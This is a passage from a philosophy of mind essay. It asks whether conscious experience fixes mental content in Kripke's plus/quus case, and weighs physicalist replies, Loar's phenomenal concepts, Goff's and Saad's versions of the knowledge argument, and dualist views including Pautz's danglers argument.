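This may not reassure a phenomenal intentionalist, because Phenomenal fixing is a claim about every possible thinker. It implies that, necessarily, anyone whose experience is like Ann's is thinking of plus. If "experience like Ann's" could refer to either a neural or a functional property, then this is two claims, which face different objections. One might be true and the other false, and then there would be no fact about whether experience fixes content.

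### What physicalists can say

Some physicalists will be willing to accept vagueness about experience. Vagueness about whether someone is having any experience at all is easier to accept than vagueness about what an experience is like. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries, and uses this to resist an argument that it doesn't matter what a conscious system is made of. Pautz also allows that it might be indeterminate when a creature's experiences begin. But a post on the Brains blog, *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, defends the view that a mental state either is phenomenally conscious or isn't. Even being only partly awake is definitely like something. Vague boundaries wouldn't help with Karl anyway, since he is clearly having an experience.

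If physicalists accept that there is no fact about what Karl's hallucination is like, they can still hold that experience fixes content. On one way of making "conscious of" precise, Karl has a bluish experience and represents blue; on the other, he has a yellowish experience and represents yellow. But physicalists can no longer rely on experience to eliminate indeterminacy, as Horgan and Tienson did when they replied to Quine by appealing to what it is like to think about rabbits. If Karl's hallucination can seem perfectly definite to him while there is no fact about whether it is bluish or yellowish, then it can seem to Ann that she is definitely thinking of plus while there is no fact about whether she means plus or quus.

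Pautz uses everyday examples to answer physicalists who might say that experience is indeterminate only in odd cases, such as Middle Earth. They could point out that many useful words have no clear application in circumstances that nobody expected. But suppose a child smells spilt perfume. A chemical property of the vapour causes a neural property in her brain, which causes her to think "this is here". Dretske and Tye would say that she is conscious of the chemical property, and Block and Papineau that she is conscious of the neural one. She is too young to have a theory of smells that would fit one better than the other, and nothing she does shows which she had in mind. If nothing else settles which property she is conscious of, there is no fact about whether a brain in a void could have the same experience.

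His example about colour is subtler. When you look at a tomato, the red you are conscious of might be the tomato's tendency to reflect certain proportions of photons, or a more abstract tendency to reflect certain proportions of whatever particles play the role of light. These tendencies differ only in a possible world where something other than photons plays that role, such as the massive particles that Newton's physics would allow. But if it is indeterminate which tendency you are conscious of, it is indeterminate whether someone looking at a tomato in that world has an experience of red like yours or an alien experience that you can't imagine.

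On either account, people here who look at ripe tomatoes are conscious of the colour that ripe tomatoes have, so the tomato example doesn't show that what it is like to look at a tomato here is indeterminate. The indeterminacy appears only when we compare them with someone in a very different world. Pautz would object that the person looking at the tomato is attending to one quality, so there must be a fact about which quality it is. But she could attend to it without knowing how it extends to worlds without photons. So the physicalist can reasonably say that experience fixes the content of ordinary perceptions, and that our concepts weren't developed for cases like Karl's.

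This won't help with arithmetic. Ann is an ordinary person on Earth doing an ordinary sum, so we can't set her aside as an odd case, and the tracking relations that might make up her experience already seem to fit both plus and quus.

Neural theories handle the cases of Mary and Karl most easily. If experience depends only on the brain, Karl's hallucination is like the experience each of his parents had when looking at the sky, whatever used to cause B in each population. Mary's experience likewise depends on her brain state, not on whether shells or cores are the right thing to track. Pautz thinks psychology and neuroscience support the view that the brain determines what experience is like. But he doesn't think experience can be a neural property, because an experience of something round essentially involves roundness, and neural properties don't.

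Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, denies that experience essentially involves roundness. He thinks a visual experience as of a yellow ball is an intrinsic state of the subject, "representationally dumb" in itself, which represents a ball only because of contingent connections with the subject's environment. He argues that experiences have causes and effects, whereas representing is a relation to something abstract, such as a proposition or a property that nothing has, and standing in such a relation can't cause anything. Pautz objects that representational properties could be causes because they depend on physical ones, as many philosophers think mental properties in general do. Papineau accepts this for other mental properties but not for relations to abstract things, since he thinks no science has found causes of that sort.

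If Papineau is right, there is a fact about what Karl's hallucination is like, but this doesn't settle what, if anything, it represents. It may still be indeterminate whether B represents blue or yellow, which is no more alarming than a word being ambiguous. Similarly, there could be a definite fact about what it is like for Ann to do her sum but no fact about whether she means plus or quus. A neural theorist who wants Ann's experience to settle which she means has to say that her brain state has its content by nature, which again raises the question of why that content involves plus.

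## Whether physical facts could fix content without our being able to work it out

A physicalist can hold that Ann's physical state necessitates that she is thinking of plus and not quus, and that nobody could work this out from a physical description of her, however long and accurate. Of the four claims that can't all be true, this physicalist gives up only Openness, the claim that the physical facts don't necessitate what Ann is thinking. The physicalist can also explain that Openness is tempting because we can't see how the physical facts rule out quus, and so we conclude that they don't.

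The best position for a physicalist who wants experience to fix content is probably that the physical facts fix it even if we can't work it out from them. She then doesn't have to finish the kind of theory that Fodor and Dretske were looking for. Many physicalists have long said the same thing about consciousness in general, so she isn't making up an excuse for this one problem.

### Two concepts of one state

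Their reasons come from the debate over an argument Frank Jackson published in 1982. Jackson imagines a scientist called Mary (not the Mary who lives among black and white shells) who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learnt every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes. When she leaves the room and sees a tomato, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson inferred that some facts about experience are not physical.

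A posteriori (type-B) physicalists, as Papineau describes them, agree with Jackson that Mary learns something she couldn't have deduced in her room, but deny that dualism follows. Goff, in *Grounding, Essence, and the Knowledge Argument*, illustrates their reply, which he doesn't accept, with a boy called Frank. Frank has known the Morning Star since he was five, and at eight he hears that it is Venus, which gives him a new way of thinking about something he already knew. Mary may likewise have a new way of thinking about a brain state she has been reading about for years. Her new concept is a phenomenal concept, formed from the experience itself. Philosophers call this reply the phenomenal concept strategy. According to Balog, in *Introduction to Consciousness and Content; a book of essays by Brian Loar*, it began with Loar's paper "Phenomenal States" (1990).

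Frank's case is easier to understand than Mary's. When two concepts pick out the same thing, they usually do so by different features. *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts* (Polcyn 2007) discusses Loar's example of alcohol. We think of alcohol as whatever makes beer and wine intoxicating, whereas a chemist's formula describes its molecules. So someone who knows that a bottle contains those molecules learns something more when she finds out that they are the intoxicating ingredient. But we think of the experience of red by what it is like, which is what makes it the experience it is, rather than by an incidental feature. If the experience is a brain state whose nature Mary already knew, there seems to be no further feature for her to learn.

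Loar thinks that this difficulty rests on a mistaken assumption, which he calls the Semantic Premise. It says that if we can't connect two concepts a priori, they can pick out the same property only if at least one of them does so by way of a contingent feature. He thinks that the lack of an a priori connection can instead be explained by a difference in how the concepts work. If you see a platypus for the first time and can recognise others afterwards, you have a concept of *that kind of animal*, even if you know nothing else about platypuses. Loar calls this a recognitional concept. A phenomenal concept is a recognitional concept that you apply to your own states, and the sample you have in mind is the state itself. The concept of a brain state, by contrast, belongs to a theory. Both concepts could pick out the same property, even though someone who had both couldn't infer that one applies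 from the fact that the other does. If Loar is right, physicalists should expect Mary's ignorance.

### Loar on directedness

Loar wanted to say something similar about content. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, he asks you to imagine looking at a series of lemons, all under the same light, and thinking "that's yellow" about each one. Afterwards someone tells you that you hallucinated a few of them. It is natural to say that all your thoughts presented their objects in the same way, even the ones that had no object. Each seemed to point at something. Loar calls this feature directedness, and thinks we can identify it in experience although it isn't a relation to anything.

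An isolated duplicate of your brain would have experiences with the same directedness as yours. Loar agrees with externalists, though, that causal and social relations determine what most of our concepts refer to, so he thinks the duplicate's concepts of shapes may not refer to shapes. You and the duplicate share how things are represented, but not what is represented. Loar compares this with one of Picasso's portraits of Marie-Thérèse Walter, which depicts an ordinary woman in a strange way, with half of her head in profile and the other half full-face.

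At the very end of the paper, Loar asks how anything in a brain could account for directedness, but he puts the question aside because it arises for all phenomenal features. He had tried to answer a similar question in his 1987 paper "Subjective Intentionality". The objection he considers in that paper, which Levine quotes in *Consciousness and Meaning*, a review of Loar's collected essays, is that internal properties "cannot motivate the ascription of, or explain, or imply" truth conditions that concern the outside world. Someone who examined Ann's brain and ignored her surroundings would find no reason to assign it any content.

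As Balog explains, Loar accepts that nobody can discern internal content from the outside, but he denies that this makes it any less physical. When Ann reflects on what one of her thoughts means, she displays the thought in her mind, without describing it or asking what caused it, so her reflection contains the thought itself. A neuroscientist who studies the same state will think about it in another way. Neither can deduce what the other knows, but there could still be only one state.

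Loar doesn't use directedness to explain arithmetical thoughts. He groups logical concepts, and presumably mathematical ones, with those whose reference doesn't depend on the thinker's surroundings. What such a concept means depends on its conceptual role, its connections with other thoughts. Any concept with the role of "and" thereby means *and*. To say what "and" refers to, we need only say that "P and Q" is true if and only if P and Q. If a foreign word has the same role as ours, we interpret it the same way. This may be enough for "and". But Ann could say that "x plus y" refers to x plus y even if she had always meant quus, because she would be using "plus" to mean quus when she said it. Saying that her concept has the same role as ours helps only if something already makes ours a concept of addition.

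In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt objects that Loar restricts phenomenal character to the familiar sensory kinds, which Pitt thinks can't account for the content of concepts. On Loar's theory, nonperceptual concepts get their directedness through their connections with perceptual ones. So a physicalist who wants the experience of thinking to settle that Ann means plus must go further than Loar did, by accepting cognitive phenomenology and then defending its physical status as he defended that of pain.

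### What Mary knows about "plus"

In 2012 Goff argued that it is extremely difficult to be a physicalist about cognitive phenomenology. He adapts Jackson's story. Mary now studies the brain of someone who is listening to a sentence containing the word "plus" and understands it. If we let Ann be the listener, the argument goes like this:

1. Mary knows every intrinsic physical fact about Ann's brain.
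2. Consciousness is inside the head.
3. So if there is a physical fact about what Ann experiences "plus" to mean, Mary knows it.
4. Mary doesn't know what Ann experiences "plus" to mean.
5. If Mary gained access to Ann's experience of understanding the word, she would learn that Ann experiences it to mean plus rather than quus.
6. So there is a fact about Ann's experience that isn't physical.

The premise that consciousness is inside the head prevents physicalists from appealing to what caused Ann's states in the past or what they evolved to do. Goff thinks it also prevents them from appealing to Lewis's idea that addition is a more natural function than quaddition. Lewis's theory would apply to a brain in a vat as well as it does to Ann, since addition is presumably just as natural wherever you are. But what goes on in Ann's head doesn't make addition natural, so the theory still explains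 the content of her states partly by something outside her head.

Goff uses Kripke's puzzle to argue that Mary doesn't know what Ann experiences "plus" to mean, since everything Mary knows about Ann's neurons seems to fit both plus and quus. His argument concerns only narrow content. He says it would take more work to get from the claim that someone experiences "plus" to mean plus to the claim that she means plus by it.

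A physicalist who follows Loar can accept every premise and still reject the conclusion. She agrees that Mary knows the physical fact that makes up Ann's experience of "plus", and knows it as the fact that certain cells are firing in a certain pattern. But Mary doesn't know that this is the fact that Ann experiences "plus" to mean plus, just as young Frank could know that the Morning Star was bright without knowing that Venus was. The conclusion follows only if Mary would have to recognise the fact about meaning under its physical description, and the premises don't guarantee that she would.

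Goff anticipated the reply and thought it less plausible for meaning than for colour. Mary seems to rule out a real possibility when she gains access to Ann's experience, since until then, for all Mary knew, Ann might have meant quus. If Mary had learnt only a new way of thinking about an old fact, she wouldn't have ruled anything out.

### A version with fewer assumptions

Bradford Saad, who also thinks that cognitive phenomenology supports dualism, isn't persuaded by this comparison. Goff's claim that Mary learns that Ann means plus *rather than quus* suggests that she is eliminating a possibility. But we can also say that Mary learns that seeing tomatoes involves a reddish quality rather than a blackish or whitish one. Once we describe both cases alike, Mary rules out as much in one as in the other.

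Saad also thinks that Goff assumes more than he needs to. Tracking theorists reject the premise that consciousness is inside the head, and so do naive realists, who think that seeing a tomato consists partly in the tomato's being there. Even someone who thinks that the brain determines what experience is like may hold that experience is a relation to an abstract content, which has no location and so isn't in the head.

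Another assumption is that what Ann experiences is a meaning. One can believe in cognitive phenomenology and deny this. On some views, the experience of thinking is only one of the facts that determine content. On others, it belongs to the attitude, such as judging or hoping, and not to what one judges or hopes.

The claim that Mary learns that Ann *doesn't* experience "plus" to mean quus faces a subtler problem. Physicalists don't have to show that every negative truth follows from the physical facts. No list of physical facts implies that there are no immaterial ghosts, because one could always add a ghost without changing anything on the list. So philosophers usually take physicalism to claim that the physical facts, together with the statement that there is nothing else, imply everything. Mary might not know whether Ann has an additional, nonphysical experience of quus, but that would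 be no more of a problem for physicalism than not knowing whether there is a ghost in the room.

Saad solves this problem by letting Mary suppose throughout that the positive facts she has are all the positive facts there are. She can then infer from her physical knowledge that Ann has no experience of quus. But she still can't infer that Ann has an experience of thinking *which lacks* quus as its content, because she can't tell that Ann has an experience of thinking at all. Here is his version of the argument, again with Ann as the subject:

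1. Mary knows all the physical facts about Ann and all the facts about Ann's sensory experience.
2. When Mary gains access to Ann's cognitive phenomenology, she learns a further fact about it.
3. So there is a fact about Ann's cognitive phenomenology that is distinct from all the physical and sensory facts.

Mary now knows about Ann's surroundings, schooling and ancestors as well as her brain, so a physicalist can't reply that the meaning depends on facts outside Ann's head that Mary lacked. Mary also knows what all of Ann's sensations and images are like, so whatever she learns must be due to thinking itself.

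This is a better argument than Goff's, but Loar's reply still works against it. Mary could gain new knowledge without learning a fact distinct from those she already knew. Saad accepts that, at least initially, this reply is as good here as it is against Jackson, but he thinks cognitive phenomenology causes trouble for the reply itself.

### Concepts that are partly conscious

A physicalist who uses the phenomenal concept strategy ambitiously has to explain in physical terms how we come to have phenomenal concepts, and show that our having them explains why Mary can't deduce what experience is like. The explanation also has to imply that we should expect Mary's ignorance if physicalism is true.

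If having a concept is a matter of storing information and drawing inferences, it seems reasonable to hope for a physical explanation of phenomenal concepts, since cognitive science looks well suited to explaining those abilities. But suppose there is something it is like to think, and this is part of what makes a concept the concept it is. Then Mary's concept of reddish experience has a phenomenal side of its own, which she experiences when she consciously judges that tomatoes cause reddish experiences. The physicalist must explain this phenomenal side too, and Saad's argument applies directly to it, since Mary couldn't have deduced it from the physical facts.

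A natural response for the physicalist is to use the strategy again and say that Mary's ignorance about the experience of judging is due to a further phenomenal concept, a concept of judging. But that concept also has a phenomenal side, so each such response relies on something whose physical status Saad is questioning.

A physicalist can resist this to some extent. Mary may be unable to make the inference simply because the two kinds of concept are not inferentially connected, and the way the brain stores and uses concepts could explain why they aren't, regardless of what it is like to use them. Similarly, a dead battery may completely explain why a car won't start, even if we can't explain why the car is blue.

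This answer is less convincing from a physicalist who is also a phenomenal intentionalist, because she thinks all content comes at least partly from consciousness. When Mary thinks of her experience as *that kind of experience*, consciousness must help make this a thought about the experience and not about something else. So the physicalist can't finish explaining how phenomenal concepts refer until she has explained how consciousness gives thoughts their content. But she introduced phenomenal concepts to explain why she couldn't give that second explanation. A physicalist who explains reference by causes, as Papineau does, avoids this circle.

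Saad allows a more modest use of the strategy, in which a physicalist assumes physicalism and shows that Mary's ignorance is consistent with it, without claiming that we should expect her ignorance if physicalism is true. He thinks his argument has little force against this use. The physicalist can then say that Mary's ignorance doesn't refute physicalism, although it might still be some evidence against it.

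### What our concepts reveal

Our inability to deduce one thing from another is sometimes good evidence that they are distinct. Goff thinks this depends on how much our concepts reveal about what they pick out. A transparent concept reveals the nature of the thing. If you have the concept of a sphere and are clever enough, you can work out by reasoning alone that every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from its centre. An opaque concept reveals nothing about the thing's nature. Our concept of water is an example, since nobody could work out by reasoning alone that water is H2O.

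If the concept of reddish experience is opaque, Mary's ignorance doesn't threaten physicalism, because she has only gained a new way to refer to something. But Goff argues that if both the phenomenal concept and the neuroscientific one are transparent, anyone who had both should be able to match them up. He uses Martine Nida-Rümelin's example of Marianna, who is brought up like Mary but, on leaving her room, sees only an arbitrarily painted object and isn't told its colour. If her new concept and her textbooks both revealed the nature of her experience, she should be able to tell which of the states in the textbooks she is in, but very plausibly she can't. Goff concludes that physicalism is false if our phenomenal concepts are transparent, as he believes, and physical science reveals the nature of the properties it describes.

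A physicalist can avoid this conclusion by saying that phenomenal concepts are opaque. This is a good answer for many purposes, but it is awkward for someone who believes that her thoughts are determinate because of how they seem to her. Horgan and Tienson, for example, answered Quine by appealing to what it is like to think about rabbits. If Ann's concept of her own thinking reveals nothing about the nature of that thinking, then for all she can tell from the inside, her state might fit plus and quus equally well.

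The physicalist might say that the concept reveals part of the nature of Ann's state, that it is about plus, but not that it consists of neurons firing. Goff calls such concepts translucent, and wants the physicalist to tell us which features they reveal and why those features don't let Marianna match her experience to a brain state. In Ann's case the revealed feature would be her thinking of plus, which a physicalist has to say is also physical. The physicalist then can't explain our failure to deduce this feature by saying that our concept hides its nature. She would have to say that we can know the nature of one thing in two ways without being able to tell that it is one thing. Some philosophers defend this, but Goff thinks it is much more problematic than having two names for Venus.

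Polcyn objects to Loar on similar grounds. If two concepts each pick out a property directly, without going through a contingent feature, he doesn't understand how it could take empirical investigation to discover that they pick out the same property. He also complains that Loar doesn't explain why the phenomenal concept and the physical one should pick out the same thing. Loar can reply, as the neural identity theorist did, that identities don't need explaining, but he would still need evidence for the identity.

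Levine finds it harder to believe that content is identical to something neurological than that sensory qualities are. He finds it difficult to accept that the reddish character of an experience just is a neurological state, and more difficult to accept that being presented with something reddish is one. Thinking of an infinite function seems even less like a neurological state, though this may only reflect how little we understand about thinking.

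Physicalists could also explain Mary's ignorance by the limits of physics rather than by our concepts of experience. Physics describes how mass resists acceleration and attracts other masses. Russellian monists hold that physics leaves out what mass is in itself, and that the hidden natures of such properties account for consciousness. Goff grants, for the sake of argument, that this view is a form of physicalism. If it is true, Mary knows everything in physics but not all the physical facts, and the ones she doesn't know could fix what Ann is thinking.

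Saad argues that this suggestion is less appealing for thought than for colour. We can imagine that the redness that seems to be spread over a tomato is really in the brain. But we have no idea what it would be for the addition function to be spread over a tomato, so we can't imagine that it is really in the brain instead. It is also hard to see how a small stock of hidden natures could account for the enormous variety of thoughts as well as sensations. A Russellian monist could consistently reply that she never claimed we could imagine the hidden natures, but this gives us no reason to think that they distinguish plus from quus.

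### Missing facts and missing knowledge

Nerlich (1971), in *A Scrutiny of Reference*, distinguishes two parts of Quine's conclusion about reference. The first is that nothing fixes which of several alternatives a general term refers to. The second is that no scrutiny of the term, or of the occasions on which people use it, could settle the matter. An a posteriori physicalist can accept something like the second part without the first. She agrees that you could examine a speaker's words, behaviour and neurons forever without being able to deduce that he means rabbits, but she thinks he determinately means rabbits.

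Quine wouldn't have separated the question of whether physical facts fix content from the question of whether we can work it out, because he thought that when we can't work out what someone means, there is no fact to find. But his argument leaves out facts about speakers' brains, so it gives the physicalist little reason to conclude that there is no fact about what someone means just because we can't work it out.

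Kripke's argument is harder to deal with. His sceptic claims that even if God looked into my mind, he couldn't determine that I meant addition. Kripke intends this as a claim about facts, though he states it in terms of knowledge, since if someone who overlooks nothing can't find the fact, it isn't there.

The physicalist can ask in what terms God is supposed to know my mind. If he has only a complete physical description, he is in Mary's position, and his failure to deduce what I mean doesn't show that the physical facts don't fix it. If he also knows what my thoughts are like for me, phenomenal intentionalists think he would find that I mean addition. Kripke would disagree, but only because he thinks experiences are like headaches.

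However, Kripke doesn't argue only from our inability to tell which function I mean. He also describes a rival function that fits all my dispositions, whereas nobody has described a liquid other than water that fits the list of molecules in a glass of water just as well. If I mean whatever function fits my dispositions, then Kripke has shown that no fact settles which function that is, not just that we can't tell.

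Kripke hasn't shown this for the physical state that constitutes Ann's experience, because no one has said which state that is or what it would be for the state to fit a function. The sceptic can say only that he doesn't see how such a state could be about plus. So Kripke's argument is strong against definite proposals but weak against a physicalist who doesn't make one. It would be odd, though, to count her lack of a specific proposal in her favour.

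Loar couldn't have been satisfied with this defence. Levine explains that Loar objected to non-reductive physicalism for leaving unexplained why there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Loar thinks we should identify mental properties with functional ones on empirical grounds, and then derive the functional facts from the physical facts. So someone who follows him has to say which functional property thinking of plus is, and what empirical evidence supports that identification.

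Mary could collect some evidence, since she can presumably add. She might scan her own brain while she thinks that two plus two equals four. If Ann's brain is in the same state, Mary can infer that Ann is also thinking about plus and not quus. She hasn't deduced this from the physical facts, because she is relying on her knowledge of her own thoughts. But scientists who want to identify pain with a brain state rely on the same sort of knowledge.

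Mary's conclusion has the same weakness as Ann's own reports, because a scientist who meant quus would put it in the same words. Loar's account of reflection helps to explain why. If Mary's reflection on what she means contains the thought she is reflecting on, it takes on whatever content the thought has. Reflecting in this way protects her from error, but it would protect her equally if her thought were indeterminate between plus and quus, so her confidence that she means plus isn't evidence that her thought is determinate.

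### A comparison with Fodor and Lewis

Naturalists who don't think consciousness has anything to do with content can hold that physical facts fix content in a way we can't deduce. Fodor could say that a certain causal relation just is representation, that we can't know this a priori, and that this is why Kripke's sceptic seems to make sense. Loar's work suggests that the idea doesn't depend on phenomenal intentionality. He used it to defend internal content in 1987, and later wrote that his account then was not "phenomenal" in the way his 2003 account is.

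The phenomenal intentionalist mainly gains an explanation of why facts about content are so hard to derive from physical facts. We already have reason to think there is a gap between physical descriptions and descriptions of what experience is like. If content comes from experience, we should expect a gap between physical descriptions and content too. A naturalist like Fodor needs a separate account of our concept of representation to explain this gap, or else he must hope that someone will eventually produce a theory that closes it. Every failed theory is some evidence against him, but not against the phenomenal intentionalist, who never predicted that anyone would succeed. But this also makes her view harder to test.

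If she is an internalist, she can also say that an isolated duplicate of Ann's brain conceives of things exactly as Ann does. Fodor can't say this if representation is a causal relation to the environment. This is an advantage only if you share the intuition about isolated brains. Loar claims only that externalists have not shown the intuition to be incoherent.

The physicalist phenomenal intentionalist doesn't gain any determinacy, because Pautz's point about functional theories applies here too. Fodor and Lewis can appeal to whatever physical property makes Ann's thought determinate, even if nobody can deduce that it does.

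She also hasn't shown that Openness is false, only that Mary's ignorance doesn't prove it true. She rejects it because she accepts the other three claims, which together imply that it is false. A dualist who finds Openness more convincing than physicalism can use the same evidence about Ann and Mary to argue from Openness against physicalism. Choosing between the two views depends on how strong the independent reasons for physicalism are, and on whether a dualist can better explain why Ann's experience goes with plus.

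## If phenomenal states are not physical

A dualist rejects Physicalism about experience, the claim that the physical facts necessitate what Ann's experience is like. The dualist can then accept the other three claims together: Ann is thinking of plus and not quus, her experience makes this so, and the physical facts leave it open. Suppose Ann's brain is in state M when she judges that two plus two equals four, and a law of nature gives anyone in M the experience of thinking of plus. For the dualist, this experience is a further fact, and it settles that Ann is thinking of plus, which M and the other physical facts do not. Consciousness would then add determinacy beyond the physical facts, which it could not do on any of the physicalist views.

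### Two worlds with the same physics

We can imagine a second world that matches ours particle for particle throughout its history, but where M goes with the experience of thinking of quus. Ann's counterpart there had the same teachers as Ann, did the same homework and gives the same answers. She also says "I mean plus, not quus". But if experience fixes content, she is thinking of quus. In a third world, which philosophers call a zombie world, the physical facts are again the same as ours, but no brain state goes with any experience. If all representation comes from consciousness, nobody there is thinking about anything.

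The dualist thinks these worlds are possible, which is all that Openness requires, but she doesn't believe that we live in either of them. She must not count the laws that connect brains with experience among the physical facts, or the physical facts would necessitate that Ann is thinking of plus. Leaving the laws out seems reasonable, since they are partly about experiences, which a dualist doesn't think are physical.

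These worlds are awkward for anyone who, like Horgan and Graham, thinks it is just obvious that our thoughts are determinate. Pautz points out that the people he imagines, who are like us in every physical and sensory respect but have no cognitive phenomenology, would also say this is obvious. By Horgan and Graham's own standards, these people would be wrong, so Pautz concludes that Horgan and Graham have to regard introspection as highly fallible on this question.

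A dualist can answer that Ann has evidence these people lack, namely the experience itself. Similarly, someone who sees a table may have a better reason to believe in it than someone who hallucinates one, even if both would say the same thing. But Ann's saying "it's obvious" has the same physical causes as her counterpart's saying it. So our inclination to say it doesn't by itself show that we are better off than they are.

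### Horgan on experience and the brain

Graham, Horgan and Tienson say that their combination of views might be "tantamount to dualism". Whether it is depends on how experience is connected to the brain, and their claims are consistent only if that connection is weaker than metaphysical necessitation.

Horgan and Tienson had already described the connection between brain and experience as weaker in 2002. They wrote that what a mental state is like presumably "depends nomologically on what is going on in your brain", meaning by a law of nature. But they insisted that phenomenology determines content constitutively and not merely by law. So on their view M brings about Ann's experience by law, while her experience could not possibly occur without her thinking of plus. Together, these give only a lawful connection between M and thinking of plus.

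They say in a footnote that experience depends constitutively on nothing beyond phenomenology itself, although in humans it presumably depends by law on certain brain states. A reader might otherwise infer that it depends constitutively on the brain, because at one stage of their argument they claim that it does not depend constitutively on anything outside the brain.

This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a connection that holds by law might also hold with metaphysical necessity. (Pautz cites a later paper of Horgan's when he describes a view on which the connections are brute metaphysical necessities.) But Horgan and Tienson also write that it "seems inexplicable" why a given brain process should go with this experience rather than another, or none. In 1993 Horgan had argued that physicalists must deny that physical states give rise to higher-level properties through basic laws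 that nothing explains. Unless someone finds an explanation, his 2002 view is not physicalist by his own standard. The word "tantamount" seems to express reluctance about the label, not a different position.

Horgan and Tienson's reason for thinking that experience depends only on the brain fits the lawful reading. A barn affects your experience only through your eyes, and your eyes affect it only by sending impulses to your brain. If something else had caused the same brain activity, your experience would have been the same. This argument is about causes, so it supports a law that links experience to brain activity alone. A brain in a vat that matched yours would therefore share your thoughts about plus in our world, but it might not in a world with different laws.

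### A feel that fits quus

An experience does not settle what Ann means just by being non-physical. Kripke's (1982) objection to explaining meaning by a headache-like feel applies equally if the feel is non-physical. Even if the laws gave Ann a distinctive glow whenever she used the word "plus", someone who had always meant quus could have felt the same glow.

Pautz describes the kind of experience Kripke had in mind as a raw feel, like a depression that isn't about anything, as opposed to sadness that a friend is leaving. Kripke's objection is very strong if the experience of thinking of plus resembles a raw feel. A dualist doesn't help solve the puzzle by adding only raw feels to the physical facts.

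She could instead say that the experience has plus built into it. Pautz distinguishes two forms this view could take if the experience is not a physical property. On the first, the experience is simple, as G. E. Moore thought goodness was, and we can't say what it consists in. That anyone who has it believes something about plus is a brute fact. I find it hard to see how this improves on the glow. The dualist has a law that connects M to a simple property, and then needs a second unexplained connection from that property to plus.

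On the second form, having the experience consists in standing in a certain relation, such as judging, to a content about plus. The experience then rules out quus, just as being married to Bob rules out being married only to Carl. This form also explains why, as Horgan and Tienson think, changing a thought's content, or changing the attitude from believing to hoping or wondering, always changes what the thought is like. So the dualist should prefer it. But it answers Kripke because the experience is already about plus. The experience's being non-physical matters only because it lets the dualist agree that the physical facts leave the content open.

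### A law for every thought

The dualist still has to explain why Ann's brain produces this experience and not one of thinking of quus. Pautz's "danglers" argument is that she can't. He takes the word from Smart, who used it for laws connecting brain states with sensations that would hang loose from the rest of science. The argument applies to anyone who thinks that cognitive phenomenology fixes content but isn't identical to any neural, functional or tracking property. For Ann, it goes like this:

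1. The experience of thinking of plus is distinct from all of Ann's neural, functional and tracking properties.
2. Ann doesn't have the experience by luck. Some physical property of hers, say M, ensures that she has it.
3. So there is a law that anyone with M has this experience, and therefore thinks of plus and not quus.
4. Nothing explains this law. It doesn't follow from the laws of physics or from any other more basic truth.
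5. Other thoughts need other unexplained laws that connect them with other physical properties.
6. We should believe in as few unexplained laws as we can.
7. So we have a strong reason not to believe that cognitive phenomenology fixes content in this way.

The argument is the same whichever physical property M is. Strawson guesses that cognitive experience depends on neural properties somewhere near the sensory regions of the brain. Someone else might think it depends on how Ann is disposed to draw inferences. Either way, a law links a physical property to plus, and we can describe a rival law that links the same property to quus.

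Horgan and Tienson would probably accept the fourth step. They say that the "hard problem", Chalmers's name for the problem of explaining why a physical state comes with a particular experience, is larger than people have thought. Many philosophers had hoped that thought would be easier to explain than sensation. But if thinking has a phenomenal character that is already about something, we also have to explain why a physical state is directed at exactly this content, which they call "a very hard problem indeed". Horgan and Tienson treat this as an open problem, while Pautz treats it as a reason to disbelieve the theory.

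A dualist might first reply that she already believes in basic laws of this kind for pains and colours, so she isn't adding a new kind of law. This helps, but she could need far more of them. There are infinitely many contents that one could believe, hope or wonder about, and if each combination of attitude and content has its own phenomenal character, each seems to need its own law.

The dualist had better say that the laws are few and systematic, just as one law of gravitation covers every pair of masses. Perhaps there is a law for each simple concept, such as *plus* or *two*, and a further law about how they combine, which would make the list long but finite. Or perhaps one law covers every concept, for example that a thinker's experience has the simplest content that fits her dispositions. Since addition is simpler than quaddition, Ann would then think of plus, and the same law would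 cover her thoughts about multiplication, rabbits and everything else.

Such a law would be much better than a list, but a dualist who accepts it is very close to Lewis, who also thinks that the right interpretation of Ann fits her dispositions and assigns her natural contents when it can. The only difference is that Lewis takes this to be part of what it is to think of plus, while the dualist takes it to be a contingent law. If the physical facts and simplicity together single out plus, it's harder to insist that only an additional experience could make Ann mean it. So the more systematic the laws are, the weaker the dualist's case for Openness seems to be.

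Horgan and Tienson couldn't easily accept this law anyway, because their laws have to start from what is inside Ann's head, and her dispositions to behave involve things outside her brain. Pautz also doubts that any general rule leads from what is inside the head to contents. If a group of cells fires four times a second, nothing about the cells makes seconds the right unit for reading off a number. But a dualist, unlike the neural identity theorist, can suppose that a law of nature favours one interval of time, much as the laws of physics single out one speed, the speed of light. Such a law could connect these cells with four and not with 240, their rate per minute. Nothing rules this law out, but it would be very odd, and it gives us no idea what a law for plus would look like.

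The dualist can also reply that every theory must take some claims as basic. The tracking theorist may have to say that awareness just is tracking-17 and not tracking-18, and the neural identity theorist that M just is judging with plus. Pautz agrees that everyone must accept some basic truths, including the fundamental laws of nature and the truths of logic, and he says the danglers argument is "not a knockdown argument". He also accepts some danglers himself, since he favours a view on which sensory experience represents things in a way that we can't reduce to physical facts. He objects to adding further laws for thought because he thinks sensory experience and functional facts are enough.

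So the strength of the argument depends on whether a theory with fewer basic laws can explain how Ann means plus. If one can, we should prefer it. If none can, a dualist may reasonably think it better to accept many basic laws than to deny that there is any fact about what anyone means. But someone who isn't already sure that Ann's thought is determinate could just as reasonably take the number of laws as a reason to doubt that it is.

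### Ross's argument without phenomenology

James Ross also argued that determinate thoughts can't be wholly physical, but he didn't rely on any claim about what thinking is like. He published the argument as Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, sets it out in three steps, which come to this:

1. Whenever someone thinks formally, there is a fact about exactly which form her thinking has.
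2. There is never such a fact about a physical process.
3. So thinking formally can't be a physical process.

Formal thinking is the kind we do in logic and mathematics, such as adding, squaring a number or drawing a valid inference. Ross allows that it may have a physical medium, as when you add out loud, but denies that it is merely a physical process.

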